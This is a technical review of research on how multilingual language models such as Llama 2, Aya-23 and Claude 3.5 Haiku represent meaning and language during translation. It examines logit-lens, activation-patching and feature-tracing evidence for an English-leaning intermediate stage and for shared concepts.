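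Some of the contrast between the models may come from their vocabularies. Zhong and colleagues score a word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and, unlike Körner and colleagues, don't correct for length. Llama 2 splits many Japanese characters into bytes, so Japanese words take more tokens and get lower scores. Swallow and LLM-jp have larger vocabularies, of 43,176 and 96,867 tokens.

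They also asked Llama 2, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school year begins. The middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start. The correct answer, April, appeared only in the later layers. Translation alone would have produced September in Japanese, so at least in this example, the later layers changed the content of the answer as well as its language.

Trinley and colleagues studied Aya-23, a model with 8 billion parameters and a more balanced mix of languages. When it translated from English into Chinese, several languages had noticeable probabilities in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English still had the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B showed mostly English until the final layers, and Chinese-LLaMA-2 showed mostly Chinese. Across 54 translation tasks, Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama 3.1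 for 8 of the 13 languages they tracked.

This example has two weaknesses. English was the source language, so its high probability may partly reflect the word in the prompt. Japanese and Chinese also share many characters, so some of what was counted as Japanese may be Chinese. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that a little overlap probably remains.

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) avoided the first problem by using 16,146 word-translation prompts in nine languages, with English as neither the source nor the target. English words still had a fairly high probability in Llama 2 7B. Their probability was lower in Aya-23 8B and lowest in Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three. This is good evidence that the English signal depends on the model and that translation doesn't require it.

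The most extreme case is mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose training text had no dominant language. *Separating Syntax from Language* reports no English signal in mGPT's inner layers when it translated short sentences. Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B did show English words, already in the word order of the target language. A model can evidently translate without passing through states that the lens decodes as English. But mGPT is also much smaller than the other two models, so its balanced training may not be the only reason for the difference.

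### The kind of word matters

Schut and colleagues studied ordinary text instead of single answers. They had four models write sentences from open-ended prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the lens showed each word's English equivalent before the model produced the word. In one French example, Llama 3.1 70B wrote about a boat on a lake. The words "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) first appeared in English, but "du" (of the) and "le" (the) didn't.

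Nouns and verbs often went through English in all four models, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Aya-23 35B and Llama 3.1 70B. For Mandarin, whose written words can't be mistaken for English ones, the share of words with an English stage was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23 35B.

These results make the word lists used in most single-word experiments look less representative. Nouns are the words most likely to show an English stage, so a list of nouns can't support the claim that everything a model writes passes through English. However, the contrast with small grammatical words may be somewhat exaggerated. "Du" has no one-word English equivalent that the lens could detect, and a model can often predict such a word from the French text just before it.

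Schut and colleagues also intervened in the models with steering vectors, which are added to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. Subtracting the model's internal state for "hate" from its state for "love", for example, gives a vector for "love". The researchers added one vector for a topic and another for the output language, then checked whether the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the topic word. Topic vectors made from English text generally worked best, even when the output was in another language.

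They take this as evidence against a universal space of meanings, in which vectors from every language should work equally well. It is evidence against a space that treats all languages alike, but much weaker evidence against the one Wendler and colleagues propose, which is biased towards English. English text may also yield cleaner vectors because the models know English best. Vectors for the same topic in different languages were fairly similar, as we would expect if the languages share at least part of their representation.

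Schut and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from differences between the tasks. A translation prompt has one obvious answer, while an open-ended sentence can continue in many ways. A model may also encode a concept in several forms and use only some of them to generate text.

### Finding the meaning but missing the word

If a model works out the answer before putting it into the target language, it can fail at either step. Wendler and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2 7B, whose middle layers occasionally had the right English word for Estonian fill-in-the-blank questions that the model couldn't answer.

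*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* measures this. The researchers had Aya-23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B translate 400 words, split equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, for 108 language pairs. They used the lens to read a whole word from each of the last ten layers. They counted the meaning as found if any layer before the final one gave a correct word in any language except the source language. For example, when a model translated the Spanish "lento" (slow) into Uzbek, a late layer gave the Vietnamese "chậm", which also means "slow".

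The measure they calculate is the share of failures in which the model had found the meaning:

$$\text{TLP} = \frac{N_{\text{found}} - N_{\text{correct}}}{N - N_{\text{correct}}}$$

TLP stands for translation loss proportion, $N$ is the number of words, $N_{\text{found}}$ is the number whose meaning the model found, and $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number it translated correctly. In another example with invented numbers, a model finds the meaning of 70 of 100 words and translates 40 correctly. It fails on 60 words but had found the meaning of 30 of them, so the TLP is 50%.

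The TLP was above 50% for 65% of the language pairs in Aya-23 and 78% in Llama 3.1, where it reached 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi. In these cases the model mostly identified the word's meaning but couldn't produce its translation. When translating from Telugu, Aya-23 often failed earlier. For Telugu to Cebuano, it didn't identify the meaning of 74% of the words. In translation into English, by contrast, correct English words appeared early and stayed to the end.

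The researchers ran a smaller test on Llama 3.1 70B with four language pairs. The larger model found the meaning about as often as the 8-billion-parameter model but produced the right word more often. Its TLP was lower but still high.

In the same experiment, English accounted for only 30.7% of the correct words in the middle layers of Aya-23 and 48.5% in those of Llama 3.1. The others were mostly in languages with plenty of training text. Wendler and colleagues had tracked only the English word and the target word, so they couldn't have noticed a word in a third language, such as Vietnamese. This mix of languages is better explained by a shared meaning that lies close to words in several languages than by a model that always translates into English first.

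But the two steps aren't fully separate. Aya-23 found the meaning of Spanish words 32.9 percentage points more often when the target language was English than when it was Amharic. If finding the meaning didn't depend on the target language, the two rates should have been the same.

The TLP is probably too high for some languages, because the test for finding the meaning is much more lenient than the test for the final answer. A middle layer can match any accepted word in 35 languages, and the lists average 7.5 words per concept for English and 12.9 for Russian. The final answer has to match a word in the target language, and the lists average only 1.1 words for Nepali and 1 for Amharic. If a model answers with a good Nepali synonym that isn't on the list, it counts as having found the meaning but failed to translate it. The high TLP for these languages comes partly from the dictionaries,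 though missing synonyms probably don't explain all of it.

### How much depends on the lens

A middle layer only has to produce a vector that the next layer can use, not a readable next token. If the lens gives "flower" a probability of 0.7, that doesn't mean the model has a 70% chance of outputting "flower", and a probability near zero doesn't show that the information is missing. This makes the early layers, where the lens shows no clear answer, especially hard to interpret. They may already encode that the word is "fleur" in a form the lens can't decode.

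One remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at every layer so that the vector better predicts the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because a correction trained to predict 花 could turn an English-looking state into a Chinese one and erase the signal they wanted to measure.

Bayazit and colleagues compared the two lenses with a third method that doesn't decode words. For each layer, they worked out which region each language's vectors tend to occupy, then checked which region a new vector was in. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary lens showed the most English. The tuned lens and the region method both pointed more towards the language of the question. The gap was large for Llama 3.1, where the ordinary lens still showed a strong English signal while the region method already indicated more of the question's language.

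They conclude that the methods measure different things, and say they can't tell which is closest to what the model does. The regions are also biased, because they come from text in each language. A vector might fall into the Turkish region just because the question is in Turkish, whatever the model is doing with it. So the comparison doesn't refute Wendler and colleagues' finding about Llama 2, but an English reading from the ordinary lens is weak evidence that the whole state is English.

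When researchers fit a lens to sample texts, its results can also depend on the language of those texts. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) compares versions fitted to English and to Chinese texts. On Ministral 3 8B, the two versions gave different top tokens for 64% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the layer. Versions fitted to different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%. On a Qwen model, the choice of fitting language changed the most common script from Latin to Chinese for 39 of 80 prompts. The ordinary lens needs no sample texts, but its matrix comes from a model trained mostly on English, which may have a similar effect.

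Some of the apparent preference for English may be a preference for the Latin alphabet. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, had models rewrite words from one script in another. When Llama 2 13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the lens showed the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters appeared. These pieces aren't English, but spell the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters. Saji and colleagues had earlier found such spellings in translation too, though less often.

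This could distort scores that count the possible beginnings of an English word. The Russian "музыка" (music) is "muzyka" in Latin letters, so a piece like "mu" could belong to either language. Chinese answers are less prone to this. For example, the Chinese for "flower" is "huā" in Latin letters, which starts differently from the English word, and the lens showed "flower" itself.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) finds signs that the middle layers favor English and the Latin alphabet before the model shifts to the target language. With English input and output in Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, Latin-script tokens had a combined probability of about 0.50 up to layer 15 and 0.94 by layer 19. English function words such as articles then peaked at 0.47 in layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. With Russian output, Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and reached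 0.97 by layer 33. The English input may have added to the effect.

Even a perfectly accurate lens would show only what a vector resembles. The English word could be a by-product that doesn't affect the later layers, while the model produces 花 from a part of the vector that the lens doesn't detect. To find out what the later layers use, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the translation changes. *Language Defaults Before Content* includes such a test, which replaces internal states. It located the shift towards English and Latin script in mostly the same layers as the lens did. This suggests that the default influences the output, but it doesn't show that the model needs the word "flower" to get from "fleur" to 花.

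## Swapping internal states between two prompts: are language and meaning separate?

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an internal state from the run on the donor prompt into the run on the recipient prompt, and see what the model outputs. Dumas and colleagues used this method to test whether a model represents the target language separately from the meaning of the word being translated.

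### One donor, one recipient, four possible answers

In their main example, the donor prompt translates "book" from German into Italian, and the recipient prompt translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. After five solved examples, the prompts end like this:

```
Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "
Français: "citron" - 中文: "
```

Without any intervention, the right answers are "libro" and 柠檬. Dumas and colleagues take the donor's vector at the final quotation mark after layer $j$ and put it in the same place in the recipient run:

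$$h_{\text{last}}^{(j)}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow h_{\text{last}}^{(j)}(\text{donor})$$

The remaining layers then run as usual. At the last position they start from the donor's vector, but their attention heads still read the recipient prompt at all earlier positions. So whatever the last position had collected by layer $j$ comes from the donor, and whatever it collects afterwards comes from the recipient. The two prompts differ in both concept and target language, which allows four answers:

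| Answer | What it suggests about the last position at layer $j$ |
|---|---|
| 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | neither the target language nor the concept has arrived |
| limone (lemon, in Italian) | the target language has arrived but the concept hasn't |
| 书 (book, in Chinese) | the concept has arrived but the target language hasn't |
| libro (book, in Italian) | both have arrived |

### The target language arrives first

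In Llama 2 7B, patching at layers 0 to 11 left the answer as 柠檬. At layers 12 to 16 the model tended to answer "limone", and from layer 16 or 17 onwards it answered "libro". The target language therefore reaches the last position a few layers before the concept does. The fourth possible answer, 书, didn't appear, which fits this order because the donor's vector already contains "Italian" by the time it contains "book".

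"Limone" is the most informative of the four because neither prompt would produce it on its own. The model combined the language from one prompt with the concept from the other, so at this stage the language can change while the concept stays the same.

However, this is only the order in which information arrives at the last position. The model may have computed the meaning of "citron" much earlier, at the word's own position. The order also depends on the task, and *Language Defaults Before Content* finds a different order in whole sentences.

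Dumas and colleagues also tested what the quotation mark's vector contains before layer 12. They used donor prompts with the same layout but random words and languages, so there was nothing to translate. Patching from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not hurt performance, so the vector can't yet have contained anything specific to the translation. When the donor prompt had only a label and a quotation mark, with no examples, patching lowered performance from layer 4 onward. When the random prompts used @ signs instead of quotation marks, patching hurt performance in the earliest layers but did little harm at layers 5 to 11. By then the vector seems to contain a general marker for "the answer goes here", whichever symbol the prompt uses.

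The two steps were less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where "limone" had a smaller peak. In those models, the language and the concept probably arrive at overlapping layers.

A patch can also replace just part of a vector. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) identified 92 directions in a 4,096-dimensional state that vary with the target language. Swapping only this part at layer 30 changed the answer to the other language in about 65% to 67% of cases, while swapping the rest of the state never did. This is more direct evidence that the choice of language occupies its own part of the state, although it concerns a late layer and doesn't show how the model represents the word's meaning.

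### Averaging a word over five languages

The "limone" result is compatible with two accounts of how the model represents a word. In the first, the vector for "Buch" is roughly the sum of a part for the concept and a part for German, so the model needs only one procedure per target language to turn concepts into words. In the second, concept and language are entangled, so the model has to learn a separate procedure for each pair of source and target languages. For the 13 languages in the word list, the first account would require 13 procedures and the second 156.

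To test this, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch from the quotation mark to the word being translated. They replaced the vectors at the last token of "citron" with those from "Buch", at layer $j$ and every later layer. The previously missing answer, 书, now had a high probability when the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15. After that, the word's information had apparently already reached the last position. But both accounts predict this result, since a model with a German-to-Chinese procedure could apply it to "Buch".

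The decisive test used five donor prompts for the same concept. The source languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the target languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The researchers averaged the five vectors and patched in the result. If each vector is a sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

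If concept and language are separate, averaging keeps the concept at full strength and dilutes the language parts. If they are entangled, the average blends five different representations, and the model should have trouble translating it.

The probability of 书 went up. The same happened in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya-23 8B. Averaging over five sets of examples from only one language pair, German to Italian, did not help, so the improvement came from combining languages, not just from smoothing out the effect of the examples.

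Dumas and colleagues also patched the averaged vectors into prompts that ask for a dictionary definition and let the model write a whole one. They scored the definitions by their similarity to those in BabelNet. The definitions scored about as well as, or slightly better than, those the model wrote when given the word in the normal way.

They conclude that the models use language-agnostic concepts, meaning that the part of the internal state that stands for "book" is the same whichever language the word came from. This is the most natural reading of the results, but others are possible.

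One of the five source languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, so the donor vector for 书 may itself have accounted for some of the increase. Averaging could also work without a shared concept. If the five words had unrelated vectors of equal length, their average would still have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with each of them, whereas two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The model might therefore detect the German, Dutch and Spanish words in the mixture and translate each into Chinese, with each translation making 书 more likely. This would require it to run several translation procedures at once in a prompt labelled as French, so a shared concept is still the simpler explanation.

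A shared concept may still carry traces of language. The test shows only that the vectors have enough in common for translation to work, so the concepts could still lean towards English, as Wendler and colleagues propose.

### When shared concepts appear in training

Testing only a finished model can't show whether it learned shared concepts from the start or first learned each language separately and merged them later. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B, which are versions saved at different points in its training. They used 256 pairs of nouns with human translations, covering 398 concepts, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right.

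Their donor prompts never included English or the recipient's source or target language. For a French-to-English recipient, they averaged over 42 language pairs drawn from Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. This avoids the problem with the Chinese donor in the earlier experiment.

For most language pairs, the patched model produced the donor's word at least as accurately as the unpatched model translated that word, and this held throughout training. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion of 4 trillion tokens, or 1.2% of training, so a language-specific stage could have occurred before then. The comparison is also easier to pass early in training, when the model often copied the source word instead of translating it.

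They also based their conclusion on a control experiment, which used donor vectors from prompts that only copy an English word. If the model had learned English concepts first and shared ones much later, these donors should have had a large early advantage. When the answer was in English, the English donors did best at first, but the multilingual average did nearly as well. When the answer was in Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the average and sometimes did worse.

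The experiments on two other models were less detailed. Apertus 8B passed the test at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. OLMo-2 7B, whose training data was meant to be English, also showed signs of shared concepts, but English donors generally worked better than the multilingual average. So some sharing can develop from the small amount of text in other languages found in English data, and more multilingual data seems to strengthen it.

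#### Gains that aren't better translation

In some cases the patched model scored higher than the unpatched one. Native speakers reviewed the answers and found that some of these gains came from changes in the model's behavior. For example, the French "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". The model answered "avocado" without patching and the expected "attorney" with it. Most languages have separate words for the two meanings, so averaging over many languages strengthens the intended one. Similarly, the unpatched model copied "tour" into English, while the patched model answered "tower".

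The patch supplied information that the single French word lacked, or stopped the model from copying, so these better answers don't show that the model had become better at translating. The translation of the Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Both are correct, so whether this counts as a gain depends on the word list.

The same may apply to the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found. Their answers were in Chinese, which mostly rules out copying, but some of their donor words may have been ambiguous. For example, the German "Schloss" means both "lock" and "castle", and averaging it with words that only mean "lock" would favor that meaning. The size of the improvement therefore doesn't measure how language-agnostic the concepts are. This doesn't weaken the case for shared concepts, since averaging can only select the common meaning if the vectors have something in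 common.

More of the wrong answers were partly right (a related word, or the right word with a different ending) than completely wrong. Counting only exact matches would have hidden the fact that the patch often transferred some of the meaning.

### Patching as a measuring tool

In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) used concept patching to compare three ways of training 1.3-billion-parameter models on English and one other language. In the first, each English document began with a one-sentence summary in the other language. In the second, the same summaries were separate documents. The third had no summaries.

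In their patching test, the donor prompt copies a word, such as the Japanese for "cat", and the recipient prompt translates a different Japanese word into English. The test succeeds if the model answers "cat". The table shows the success rate in percent, averaged over patches that start at layers 0 to 14 of 24:

| Direction | No summaries | Separate summaries | Attached summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
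| Japanese to English | 39.8 | 37.2 | 58.8 |
| English to Japanese | 18.6 | 24.7 | 31.4 |
| Hindi to English | 52.7 | 45.6 | 52.3 |
| English to Hindi | 36.3 | 24.1 | 46.4 |
| Bengali to English | 37.3 | 29.7 | 46.1 |
| English to Bengali | 5.4 | 1.3 | 15.4 |

Attaching the summaries worked better than keeping them separate in all six directions, although both versions contained the same text. Wang and colleagues suggest that having the same content in two languages within one document brings the concepts closer together.

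This is a weaker test of shared concepts than the one with averages. The donor and recipient have the same source language, so a model whose concepts are entangled with language would also pass if it had a good Japanese-to-English procedure. A higher rate could simply mean that the model translates better. The Bengali results are less certain than the others because they use only 374 different donor concepts, compared with 612 for Japanese, and because a ten-token limit cut off about a third of the Bengali answers.

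### Tracing smaller parts of the state

Patching a whole vector moves everything in it at once. In feature tracing, researchers instead train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. This network has many units, but only a few are active at a time. These units, called features, often respond to something recognisable, such as the idea of smallness or French text. Researchers can then estimate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer.

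Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. They led to features for largeness, which the model then turned into a word in the right language.

The researchers also changed the parts one at a time. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that track the language of the prompt changed the language of the answer. So the concept and the language could also vary separately in a different task and with a different method. English still had a special role, because the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections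 to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If this trend is general, most word-translation studies may underestimate how much larger models share between languages, because they use small open models. But Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools.

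Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, applied feature tracing to models they had trained themselves, so they could control the mix of languages. Their main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training data, and the rest was split evenly between German, French, Arabic and Chinese. For each feature $f$, they measured how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

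$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is language $l$'s share of the text sequences in which the feature was active. After rescaling, the score runs from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature equally active in all five. Scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the share of English in the training data. A model trained on only the other four languages had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6.

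This is good evidence that a shared middle stage doesn't need English, and it fits the logit-lens results for mGPT. But the score is a rough measure of shared meaning, since a feature that responds to commas would also be active in several languages. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared stage a property of the architecture, but models with only 4 layers didn't show the rise and fall, so depth seems to matter too.

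They also tried to change the output language by switching off the late features for one language and adding those for another. This moved the right word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but they usually had to adjust other features or try different strengths to make it the top answer. These features therefore influence the output language but don't fully control it.

### What a successful patch can't show

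Patching can put the model in a state that it would never produce on its own, such as the average of a word's vectors in five languages, or a vector from a German-to-Italian prompt surrounded by French and Chinese words. If the model still translates correctly, its later layers can use that state, but in normal translation they may rely on something else, such as details of the French word that the patch removed. If the translation fails, the patched vector may lack the necessary information, or may contain it in a combination that the later layers can't handle.

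The interventions on features can be even more artificial. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength.

Averaging vectors also makes the result shorter, because the parts that differ partly cancel. A patch could then fail only because the vector is too small, so *Language Defaults Before Content* rescales its averages to a normal length. Length probably matters less for Dumas and colleagues' average. They overwrite the word's position at every later layer, so the vector affects the output only through the attention heads that read it, and the models rescale vectors before the heads read them.

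A patch can also raise the score without transferring any meaning. *Language Defaults Before Content* shows this for whole sentences in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers took donor states from good translations into English, patched them into bad translations of the same sentences into another language, and measured how much closer the output came to the English reference. The gain jumped from 8.0 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16, but donor states from unrelated sentences produced almost the same jump, from 7.8 to 28.5. At layer 16, then, the patch only made the model write in English. Donor states from the same sentence gave a clear advantage only from layer 17, where the gain was 36.1 points, compared with 31.8 for unrelated sentences.

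Dumas and colleagues' design guards against this mistake. "Libro" and 书 both name the donor's concept, so a patch that only changed the language couldn't produce them. When the donor and recipient have the same content, as in these sentence experiments, researchers need an unrelated donor for comparison. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses another control, random vectors with the same average and spread as real ones.

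A patch also doesn't always erase the recipient's word. Körner and colleagues tested this with donor and recipient prompts that used the same pair of languages and differed only in the word to be translated. After the patch, the model often translated the donor's word less well than it normally would, especially in languages with less training data. Some information about the recipient's word evidently remained, perhaps because a word can span several tokens and the patch replaces only the last token's internal state, from a middle layer onwards.

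When the answers were in English, patching failed more often on the least frequent words than on common ones, and the model almost never got some of them right. For French and Spanish, the model translated the rarest words better without the patch. The evidence for shared concepts is therefore strongest for common nouns.

Finally, patching a whole vector can show that "Italian" has reached the last position by layer 12, but it can't identify which attention heads or MLP layers put it there.

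## Which attention heads and MLP layers produce the translated word

A language model can represent a task, such as translating from English into French, as a single vector. Two groups showed this in 2023, and one of them built the vector from the outputs of a few attention heads.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used few-shot prompts that list solved pairs, such as "dog → chien", and end with an unsolved word and an arrow. They copied the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer into a prompt that contained only a different word and an arrow. The model then did the task on the new word with about 80% to 90% of the accuracy it had with the examples in the prompt. Since the vector came from a prompt about another word, it must have contained something like "translate into French" rather than the answer.

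In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged each head's output at the last position over many few-shot prompts for each task. They then took prompts with shuffled answers, as Laiyk and colleagues later did for translation, patched in one head's average at a time, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they added up the averages of the ten heads with the largest effects and called the sum a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream of a prompt without examples often made the model do the task, so the English-to-French vector could make it translate a word.

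Todd and colleagues chose these heads by their average effect over several tasks, including some unrelated to translation. The heads may therefore help determine what kind of answer fits the examples, while other components find the French word.

### Prompts that no longer ask for a translation

Zhang and colleagues looked for the components that matter for translation in particular. Instead of adding something to make a model translate, they started with a prompt that it already answered correctly and damaged one component at a time. For this they needed corrupted prompts that look like translation prompts but don't ask for a translation:

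| Intact prompt | Corrupted prompt | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Translate "flower" into Chinese | Translate "flower" into Nothing | language name |
| Translate "flower" into Chinese | Translate "flower" into a silent rock | language name |
| How do you say "flower" in Chinese? | How do you eat "flower" in Chinese? | verb |
| Provide the translation of "flower" from English to Chinese | Provide the color of "flower" from English to Chinese | noun |

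They used a language model to check that each corrupted prompt was about as fluent as the original, and required more than 90% agreement among human annotators that it no longer asked for a translation. But a model may not process a strange prompt the way a person does. If asked how to eat "flower" in Chinese, it might still output 花. Most of its internal states would then hardly differ between the two prompts, and comparing them would reveal little.

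### Path patching, step by step

Patching a head's output, say in layer 14, also changes the vector that heads in later layers receive. Those heads may then attend to different words, so the change in the answer can include their effects as well as the patched head's own contribution. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) introduced path patching, which limits the test to chosen routes through the network.

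Zhang and colleagues test the route from one component to the output:

1. Run the model on the intact prompt and store the output of every attention head and MLP layer.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the intact prompt again, but replace one component's output at the last position with its output from the corrupted prompt. Hold the other heads at their stored values and let the later MLP layers recompute theirs.
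4. Compare the correct token's logit with its original value.
5. Repeat this for every component, and average each component's result over all the prompts.

The score for a component is the relative change in the logit:

$$\delta = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{original}}}{y_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the logit of 花 is 22.0 on the intact prompt. Patching one head lowers it to 21.3, so $\delta = -0.7/22.0 \approx -3.2\%$. This head counts as important because the change exceeds the 1% threshold that Zhang and colleagues use. Patching another head lowers the logit to 21.9, a change of about −0.5%, so that head doesn't count. Patching a third head might raise the logit to 22.4, which would mean that the head's normal output lowers the logit of the correct answer.

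A threshold of 1% isn't negligible. In this example it corresponds to a fall of 0.22 in the logit, which would lower the odds of 花 by about a fifth if the other logits stayed the same, since $e^{-0.22} \approx 0.80$.

Holding the other heads fixed makes the score easier to interpret, but it also hides some components. A head in layer 10 might matter only because a head in layer 16 uses its output to find the word "flower". The layer 16 head's output is fixed in this test, so the layer 10 head appears to do nothing. The test also misses heads that work at earlier positions, because a change at the position of "flower" can't reach the answer while the other heads are fixed. This kind of path patching finds the heads that deliver information to the last position, but reveals little about how the model worked out the word's meaning before that.

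### A few dozen heads in the middle layers

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of them, at most 51, matter for translating a word. According to Papernotes' *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, a third-party summary of the published study, these heads are mainly in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers.

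The middle group covers the layers in which Dumas and colleagues saw the target language and then the concept reach the last position of the same model. The two studies used different prompts and words, and one measured a whole vector while the other measured single heads, so their agreement is decent evidence that these layers bring the information needed for the translation to the last position.

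Many of the same heads matter for different language pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs that share a source or target language, such as English to Chinese and English to German, and pairs that run in opposite directions, such as English to Chinese and Chinese to English. In both comparisons, more than 60% of the important heads were the same. If each pair had 50 important heads scattered at random over the network, two pairs would share only two or three of them.

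This overlap is what we would expect if the model has one procedure for translating words and changes only the languages. But all the language pairs used the same prompt wordings and corruptions. A head that attends to whatever is in the target-language slot would turn up for every pair, so part of the overlap may reflect the shared layout of the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues then used ablation to test whether the model depends on these heads. As they switched off more of the important heads, accuracy fell below 30%, according to Papernotes. Switching off randomly chosen heads changed it by less than 2 percentage points. Ablation lets the rest of the network respond, while path patching mostly prevents this, so the heads evidently matter even when other components can compensate.

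The random heads are a rather weak control, though. Layers 12 to 20 and the last two make up only about a third of the network, so most random heads come from layers where Zhang and colleagues found few important heads. Random heads from the same layers as the important ones would have been a stricter control. It would also help to know whether the model can still do other simple tasks without the important heads, such as repeating a word or giving its opposite. If it can't, these heads may help the model answer short prompts in general.

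Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B gave similar results for Chinese to English, with a few important heads concentrated in the middle layers. The larger Llama has 1,600 heads, so the pattern doesn't depend on one network size. Mistral is the more informative replication because a different company trained it. Papernotes reports the same pattern for Swahili, Bengali and Arabic, which aren't in the main word lists.

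### What the heads attend to

To find out what the important heads do, Zhang and colleagues looked at which tokens they attend to from the last position. They describe three roles:

| Role | Where the head attends | Example in the flower prompt |
|---|---|---|
| source head | the word to translate | "flower" |
| indicator head | words that signal the task or the target language | 中文 |
| positional head | tokens at particular places in the sequence | a neighbouring token |

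Source heads correspond to the word and indicator heads to the language, the two things that have to reach the final quotation mark. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) also describes attention heads that map source-language tokens to target-language tokens. Positional heads are harder to connect to translation, and a model probably needs them for many kinds of text.

These labels are less certain than the evidence that the heads matter. An attention weight shows how strongly a head attends to a token, but the head's output also depends on the vector it takes from that token. For example, a head might give 90% of its attention to a quotation mark and 10% to "flower". If the vector from the quotation mark has length 0.1 and the one from "flower" has length 5, their contributions to the output have lengths 0.09 and 0.5. The head would look positional, although most of its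 output would come from the source word.

A head that clearly draws on 中文 could carry either the choice of language or just the fact that the line is a translation. Patching the head with its output from a prompt that asks for German would help separate these possibilities. The answer should shift towards "Blume" if the head carries the choice of language, and remain 花 if it only marks the line as a translation.

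### From the heads to the answer: the MLP layers

The heads bring the word and the instruction to the last position, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the MLP layers are largely responsible for turning them into 花. According to Papernotes, the MLP layers that matter are in layer 15 and above, and the last one has by far the largest effect. Patching it changes the correct token's logit by up to 50%.

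That figure is hard to compare with the 1% threshold for heads, because each head is one of 32 in its layer, while an MLP layer transforms the whole vector at once. The last MLP layer also comes directly before the output and may raise or lower many logits together, which would change the score without changing which word ranks first. Measuring the difference in logit between 花 and a competing word, such as "flower", would avoid this problem.

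At each MLP layer, Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely the incoming vector pointed in the direction of the source word and of the words that signal the task. They then measured how closely the vector that the layer added to the residual stream pointed towards the correct translation.

In Llama 2 7B, the incoming vector's similarity to the source word and the instruction rose and later fell, while the contribution's similarity to the translation stayed fairly level at first and then increased. Both trends changed at around layers 13, 18 and 28, compared with layers 13, 18 and 35 in Llama 2 13B and layers 13, 20 and 28 in Mistral 7B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention heads start the translation and MLP layers refine it. The last of these changes also fits the logit-lens results of Wendler and colleagues, in which the Chinese word rose steeply over the last five layers.

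The same kind of measurement appeared to show a stage close to English. When Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B translated into Chinese from a language other than English, the contributions in layers 15 to 24 were most similar to English words, and this similarity dropped sharply in layers 25 to 32. Zhang and colleagues only compared directions and didn't change the English-like part of the vectors to see how the answer changed. The result therefore doesn't causally confirm that models use English as an intermediate step, although Papernotes says it does, and it leaves open the same two explanations as the logit lens.

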